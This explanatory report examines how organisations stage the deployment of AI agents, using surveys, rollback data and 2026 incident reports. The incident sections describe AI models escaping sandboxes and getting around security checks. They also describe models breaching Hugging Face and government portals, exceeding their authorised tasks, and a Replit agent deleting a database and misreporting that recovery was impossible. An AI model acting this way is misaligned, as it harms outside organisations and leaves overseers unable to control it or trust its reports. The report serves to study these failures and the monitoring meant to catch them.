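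Services with a safety monitor provide less evidence of how well a car drives alone. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car and could stop it. A crash rate from that service measures the car and the employee together, as with the agent and its doctors in Utah. To judge the car itself, outsiders would also need to know how often the employee stepped in and how far the cars had driven.

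Waymo's comparison has an advantage over nearly everything published about office agents because federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage, but it could not simply leave out crashes. Human crash records are less complete because many minor collisions are never reported to the police, so researchers have to adjust for them. Serious crashes are harder to overlook in either set of records.

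### Why field rates can mislead

#### Easy cases come first

Organisations delegate the easiest work first, as Microsoft's maintainers did, so early error rates in the field tend to understate how often the agent would fail on harder work. When harder work is added, the overall error rate can rise even if the agent has improved. Suppose the airline's agent handles only routine refunds and gets 3% of them wrong. A better model then cuts its error rate from 3% to 2% on routine refunds and from 30% to 20% on disputed ones. The airline now lets it handle disputes too, and they make up 30% of its cases. Its overall error rate is now 7.4%, more than twice the original 3%, although it has become better at both types of case. The airline can avoid this misleading comparison by reporting a separate rate for each type, provided it defined the types before the rollout.

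#### Some errors never enter the count

Every outcome in the coding studies depends on somebody noticing a problem. If a program rounds payments incorrectly, nobody will revert the change until a customer or an accountant spots the error, which may be long after a 30-day or 90-day window has closed. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days were made in the first week. That may mean most faults are found early, or that people look closely at a change only while it is new.

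If review declines as the agent's authority grows, the measured error rate can stay flat while the true one rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the change in review goes beyond one company. At 224 organisations working on AI, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved. A random sample checked with constant effort, like the airline's, would show whether the code had improved or review had declined, but none of the coding studies has one.

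#### Hidden agents

The comparison group may also contain agents. *Comprehension Audits* traced AI use in 17% of requests at those organisations and calls this a minimum. In the study of infrastructure code, undisclosed agent requests outnumbered disclosed ones by more than two to one. If agents err in 4% of changes and people in 2%, but one in five supposedly human changes comes from an agent, the human error rate will appear to be 2.4%, and agents will seem 1.7 times as error-prone as people instead of twice. Hidden agents therefore make the difference look smaller than it is, whichever group makes fewer errors.

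#### The agent changes during the study

The requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were more than a year old when the paper appeared in September 2026. Longer studies mix several agents. The data that He and colleagues used span three major model releases, and the firm's logs don't record which model a developer used. They could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they tested a made-up release in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

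#### Companies choose what to publish

Anthropic, Microsoft and Tencent all reported on agents they had built or sold. Their reports are more than advertising, since they include unflattering numbers such as the 41.7% success rate in Microsoft's first month. But a company whose agent had done badly could have chosen not to publish, and readers can't tell how often that happened. He et al. were more independent, because the firm they studied supplied its data but took no part in the analysis. However, that firm was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so they treat its productivity gains as an upper bound for other companies.

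## What deployers say they do

Logs record what an agent did, but rarely what its owner tested beforehand or why anyone trusted it with more authority. Researchers usually learn this by asking the people who deploy agents. Asking them covers companies that publish nothing, though people may misremember, flatter themselves or misread the question.

### Restrictions on deployed agents

The most detailed study of this kind is by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected survey responses from 306 people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 concerned agents in production or a pilot, and the main results use only these. (The paper also gives the share as 82% of the 111 people who named a stage, which would be 91.)

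Respondents could skip questions, so the percentages depend on even fewer answers:

| Finding | Answers behind it |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before they need a user's input | 60 survey responses |
| 74% of systems include evaluation by people | 31 survey responses |
| 52% of agents mainly serve employees | 67 survey responses |
| 38% of respondents rank technical performance, which includes reliability, as the biggest challenge | 29 survey responses |
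| 75% of teams evaluate their agent without a benchmark | 20 interviews |

The paper's summary presents the first two figures more strongly than the questions justify. It describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents ticked every method they used and did not say which was the main one. With 31 answers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The respondents were also not a random sample of deployers, because the researchers recruited largely through agent conferences, an online course and their own networks, and these 31 had volunteered for a second set of questions.

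The summary describes the 68% as a limit on steps before "human intervention", but the question was how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its direct user. For a customer-service agent, that user is the customer, whose next message would count as input. An agent can also do damage within ten steps. The airline's agent could read a request, look up the booking, fare rules and payment history, decide, pay, write to the customer and update the record in eight steps, without a clerk approving the payment.

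The interviews are better evidence of caution because the teams described what they had built. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a fix, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. One agent that moves code to a newer software version tests its changes in the sandbox, and the changes reach the real code only after passing automated checks. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

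Teams also reported starting with their own employees, because errors do less harm inside the company and an expert is usually nearby. As at GovTech, this may make the agent look more reliable than it will be with customers. By the time of the interviews, 15 of the 20 agents served users at other companies. Sixteen followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance, and the only agent that could explore freely did so in a sandbox.

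The teams were less thorough about measurement. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring or A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the work. A company that hasn't made this comparison can't apply the airline's main gate, which requires an error rate no higher than the clerks'. Some had a reason for not comparing, since 26% said there was no meaningful process to compare with. At least two teams did something close to the airline's sampling. They had a second model score each output, and experts checked the low-scoring ones plus a random sample of the rest.

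None of the study's 13 main findings concerns shadow mode, gates or rollback. The study therefore shows how deployers restrict agents, but not what evidence leads them to relax those restrictions.

### How developers decide what to allow

Individual developers often decide what a coding agent is allowed to do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to allow an action if it only read data, and 82.2% if the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

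Respondents were less careful about the requests themselves. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one in seven testers refused a dangerous command.

Developers would still not learn everything they need to know by reading every request. In the same survey, 62.6% doubted that agents always did what they claimed to be doing. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something else.

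Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers and sells coding agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and working out a plan with it. They then watched it work or reviewed the result. They aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut saves time, but it fails if the tests miss a fault or the agent has edited them.

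### Changes to agents already in use

A deployer also has to decide whether an updated agent is better than the old one. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 17 (63%) had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is tiny, but companies that sell AI products are probably better at this than deployers in other industries, such as airlines. A company without criteria can't set a standard that an update must meet before release, and may learn from its customers that the update has made the agent worse.

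Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports that only 95 of the 1,837 people who responded in August 2025 had agents in live use. Among these, 70% of regulated companies changed their agent "stack", the models and software that make up the agent, at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated companies. Cleanlab sells software for catching AI errors and advises readers to invest in "reliability layers", so it benefits if they think agents are unstable.

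The report doesn't make clear what these companies did every three months. Its summary says they "rebuild" the stack, its main text says they "update" it, and Cleanlab does not publish the wording of the question. Installing a new model version is much less work than replacing the whole system, though either can change how the agent behaves. Cleanlab also doesn't say how many of the 95 companies were regulated. If half were, the 70% figure would have a margin of sampling error of about 13 points either way.

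Even so, changes at around this rate would leave little time to collect evidence about rare failures. If the airline checked every case for three months and found no failures, it could at best rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 5,200 before the next version reset the count.

### Sinch's rollback figure

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of companies have shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicates with customers. Sinch sells cloud communications services, so it has a commercial reason to present agents as hard to run safely without help. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* quotes Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, as saying that engineers are building safety systems that their communications infrastructure should provide.

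The sample is large. Carey (2026), in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, reports 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries. They answered whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Sinch (2026) gives these shares for the reasons:

- leaked customer data (31%)
- invented answers or a risk to the brand (22%)
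- lack of auditability, meaning the company could not trace what the agent had done (16%)
- another governance problem (4%)

The word "ever" makes it easy to answer yes. A company that paused one agent for an afternoon counts the same as one that abandoned its only agent. The 74% is also a share of companies, not of agents. A company with ten agents, each with a 13% chance of a rollback, has a 75% chance of at least one rollback.

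Sinch sometimes describes the 74% as a share of all enterprises and sometimes as a share of those with agents in production. The second is more plausible, because ITPro reports that fewer than two-thirds of respondents had agents running.

Companies that called their safeguards fully mature had a rollback rate of 81%. Sinch thinks the most likely reason is that better monitoring reveals failures other companies miss. Other possible reasons are that these companies had more agents, used them for longer, or were quicker to switch one off. A company that followed the airline's plan and stopped its agent at the 1% step would also raise the rollback rate, even though its safeguards had worked. To distinguish good rollbacks from bad ones, Sinch would need to report how many customers each failure affected before the company acted.

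### Whether caution slows risky uses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because the organisations that would deploy it are cautious. If they are right, most deployers will test agents in stages without being told to, and the riskiest uses will come last.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues offer the best support. Teams accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control, and agents that served outside customers had especially restricted workflows. Deployed agents also took fewer steps on their own than prototypes. But caution isn't the only possible explanation. Some teams limited the number of steps because the agent had to respond quickly, and a simple task may need only a few steps anyway. Pan and colleagues also recruited people whose agents had reached users, so companies that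 rushed, failed and gave up are probably missing from the study.

Adoption figures have the same problem. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June of that year, which defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. Among 595 respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share whose companies were still experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%. Among 1,035 respondents from smaller companies, the share scaling stayed at about 22%.

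Large companies are clearly deploying agents before researchers have settled how reliable they are. But "scaling" covers both agents that search internal documents and agents that pay suppliers, which are much more dangerous. The shares are also much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey's figures range from 3% in manufacturing to 12% in IT. The low figure for manufacturing fits the argument, since a mistake in a factory can injure someone, but it would also be low if agents were less useful there. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, has an interest in showing that large firms are moving ahead.

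Some evidence conflicts with this argument. Finance and banking was among the most common fields in the survey by Pan and colleagues, and 69% of the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The interviewed teams prioritized the quality of the agent's work over security. In Cleanlab's survey, regulated companies changed their agents more often than unregulated ones, which would be surprising if regulation made them slow and careful. None of this disproves the argument, because a bank's agent may only draft summaries for an employee to check, and frequent updates may be repairs.

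None of these surveys reports how many companies ran an agent in shadow mode or held it at a gate, so there is only indirect evidence of how many skip or shorten the stages of a rollout. In Cleanlab's survey, 42% of regulated companies planned to introduce approvals and review controls, which suggests that some had put agents into live use without them. A shadow run might have revealed many of the data leaks in Sinch's survey earlier, because someone could have read the agent's replies before a customer did. According to ITPro, 98% of Sinch's respondents were increasing their investment in AI, so the rollbacks do not seem to have made companies much less willing to spend.

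The argument seems strongest for actions that people recognise as dangerous, such as deleting files or using administrator rights. It is weaker for routine-looking actions that occasionally go badly wrong, because people relax after seeing many harmless cases. A developer who has carefully read 300 harmless requests still can't rule out that one in every hundred is dangerous.

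## Incidents that staged deployment caught, missed or caused

Sinch's survey counts companies that withdrew an agent but doesn't describe the failures. Incident reports describe one failure in detail, often including the stage the agent had reached, but they rarely give the number of agents that did similar work without trouble.

Most of the detailed reports from 2026 are about AI developers, whose stages differ from the airline's. A developer trains and evaluates a model, lets its own staff use it, and then releases it to customers. Training and evaluation should have no effect on the outside world, so they correspond most closely to the airline's replay and shadow mode.

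### Problems caught before release

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company gave the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report the results only in the company's Slack. The model instead followed the challenge's own instructions, which ask for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

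In a separate task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions, and when a security check stopped it, it found a way round. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, but the next stage did.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and built a monitor that follows a whole job and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out and did no damage, so the rating is fair for what happened but not for what would have happened if the command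 had run.

The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The limited stage kept the model away from customers but did not keep the GitHub post private. OpenAI closed the post quickly, though it did not state how quickly. Other participants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leaked material was a useful training method, but if it had been a customer's medical file, closing the post would have been too late to keep it private.

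OpenAI stopped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the final check before release to customers. It had planned to release the model in October but announced on September 28 that it would not do so because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, which was an improvement. Persistence also led to the GitHub post. Two cases are weak evidence, but training an agent to keep trying may also make it less likely to stop at a boundary.

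No customer received GPT-6.1 Astra, so the gate prevented any harm to customers, but there is also no record of real use to check the decision against. The two news reports give neither the limit nor the model's scores, so it's unclear how badly the model failed. They also don't state whether OpenAI set the limit in advance.

### Breaches during tests

The most serious of the 2026 incidents began in July as an OpenAI test of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards because it assumed they would stay in their sandbox, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's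 loss of control*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research nonprofit and a contractor for Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents worked together on the attack. They were among about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was the solutions to the test, stored in five datasets.

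OpenAI first said the models were looking for those solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Either way, the harm seems to have stayed small because of what the agents were looking for. The isolation had already failed, so an agent with the same access and a different goal could have done much more damage.

OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. Attempts to leave the test environment began on July 9, and the breach lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face published an account on July 16 that blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's employees didn't find traces of the attack in their own logs until the weekend of July 18 and 19. By the time the two companies spoke, around July 20, Hugging Face had brought in the FBI.

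CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to The Decoder, the company did not monitor its evaluation systems by default, and the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

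OpenAI's technical report concluded that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. So testing, which should have been the safest stage, had the weakest protection. OpenAI's account of the long-running model recommends limited deployment under close monitoring. The company had followed that advice when staff used a model, but not when it tested one. It published the account on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

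#### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website a few weeks before the hacking-test incident is more relevant to ordinary deployers, because the agent had a harmless task. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation. During internal training and evaluation, an experimental model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had difficulty finding the figure, and on June 18 it gained access to non-public parts of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and kept looking there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

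The company's review also listed activity at three other Australian agencies. At one, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. At another, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

The model was never meant for release, so only certain people could use it during training, but it had live internet access and lacked the full safeguards of public products. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these training environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead.

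#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic also found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, AFP reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A mistake in setting up a trial can therefore harm outsiders, even without a clever escape.

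#### Isolation in the airline's shadow mode

These cases give reason to doubt that the airline's shadow mode is harmless. Even with a simulated payment tool, the agent could make real payments if the test machine holds a password for the real payment system. The airline should remove such passwords, block every connection the agent doesn't need, and have someone try to break the isolation before running the agent. It should also monitor the test as closely as live use.

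A refund agent is less likely to break out than OpenAI's models, because those were among the company's most capable and ran with fewer safeguards. But the question about skin medicines was as ordinary as a refund request.

### Failures in live use

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had told it to change nothing. His experiment was not a trial stage in any useful sense, because the agent had direct access to the live data and his written instruction was the only safeguard.

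Lemkin noticed quickly because the data was gone. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the records from a backup. The agent's account of the damage was therefore a bad guide to what he should do next. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which would have made the same mistake harmless.

Cruise's driverless cars had gone through California's permit stages one by one. In August 2023 the state allowed the company to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over as a safety measure, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

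In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered roughly 5 million miles without a driver. If the estimate is right, the chance of seeing such a crash over that distance was between 5% and 40%, so the fault could easily have gone undetected during a careful expansion. The state had also made Cruise halve its fleet in August after other collisions. That reduced the number of cars that could have such a crash, but not the harm each crash could cause.

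People on the street saw the crash, but the dragging took longer to become known. California's motor vehicle department said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car pulled over, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended the permits on October 24, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting to federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

### How long failures stayed hidden

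A deleted database and a crash in the street are hard to overlook. The breaches during tests damaged nothing that the testing company could see, and it took much longer to find them:

| Breach | Began | Company responsible knew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9, 2026 | July 18–19 | 9–10 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | By August 12 | Up to 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | By July 30 | Up to 4 months |

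OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through its old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the Australian government released in November. The review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. In all, 12 weeks passed before anyone at the agency knew about the breach. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

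Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why the agency itself had not detected the breach either.

Delays like this in discovering a breach undermine any rule that a model must have a clean record before it advances. Suppose OpenAI had required four weeks without unauthorised access before moving the model to the next stage. If the Medicare breach had been the only one, the model would have passed four weeks later, because nobody knew about the breach for eight weeks.

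Detection may have improved since. OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. The article does not make clear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery, and the first would be much stronger evidence of faster detection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its tests back to November 2025, so more old cases may come to light.

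#### Evidence that nobody used

An agent's log often contains signs of trouble well before anyone reacts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed benchmark runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible about two-thirds of a run later. In the paper's example of a simulated company, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

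These were test runs, and a Claude model annotated them, so the percentages may not hold for deployed agents. Still, they support using the kind of monitor OpenAI built, which reads a whole job instead of checking one action at a time.

Wang and colleagues also found that rollback, which restores the agent to its state before the mistake, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. After a wrong payment, the airline should therefore find out why the agent paid before restarting it, or the agent may pay the same person twice.

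### What a case report can prove

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 showed that an isolated test can cause harm, and one such incident is enough to disprove the claim that these tests are harmless by definition. The breach is also relevant to the earlier calculation, in which the airline started with 90% confidence that its agent could not make a large error. That confidence rested on the software around the agent, and OpenAI had trusted its sandbox for similar reasons. The airline can still justify a high figure, but it should test its payment rule by attacking it as well as by reading the code.

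A report can also show which stage a fault got through. The long-running model's behaviour got past OpenAI's existing tests, and the fault in Cruise's cars got past several rounds of permits. A stage that misses some faults can still be useful, for example if it stops nine in ten.

No case report establishes how often a failure happens. Suppose OpenAI's review had covered 2 billion runs and found 20 breaches (both numbers are invented). At that rate of 1 in 100 million, an airline with 104,000 requests a year would expect one breach in about 960 years. But many of those runs may have been short or had no route to the internet, and the review may have missed some breaches. A refund agent also has different tools and faces different obstacles that might lead to a breach, such as a payment system that refuses a card. The airline could therefore learn almost nothing about its own agent from that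 rate.

The company responsible usually supplies most of the facts, and its early accounts can be wrong. In its September 10 email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Outside investigators help, but only with the events they are asked to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the warning signs from May, which outsiders know about largely from OpenAI's own report and from journalists.

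Some incidents become public with hardly any detail. AFP mentions in a single sentence that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login details. AFP doesn't give the deployment stage, the task or the safeguards, so a deployer can't learn much from the report.

#### Catches that nobody publishes

Companies rarely publish the faults that staged deployment catches. When a shadow run exposes a fault, no outsider has been harmed, and the company has little to gain from describing how its agent nearly failed. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is an exception, and it supports the company's policy of releasing models in steps. A Wall Street Journal report made the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra public.

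Selective publication can make staged deployment look much worse than it is. Suppose 100 companies each have an agent with a serious fault, and staging catches 90 of the faults and misses 10. If companies publish 2% of the catches and 80% of the misses become public, readers will see about two catches and eight misses. They might conclude that staging misses 80% of faults, when it misses 10%. Published cases could also make staging look better than it is, if companies hide their misses and advertise their catches.

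A legal duty to report breaches would make the count of misses more complete, as crash reporting does for driverless cars. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the company would support such a duty. It would not cover a fault that a company found in shadow mode and fixed, unless the law also required reports of near misses.
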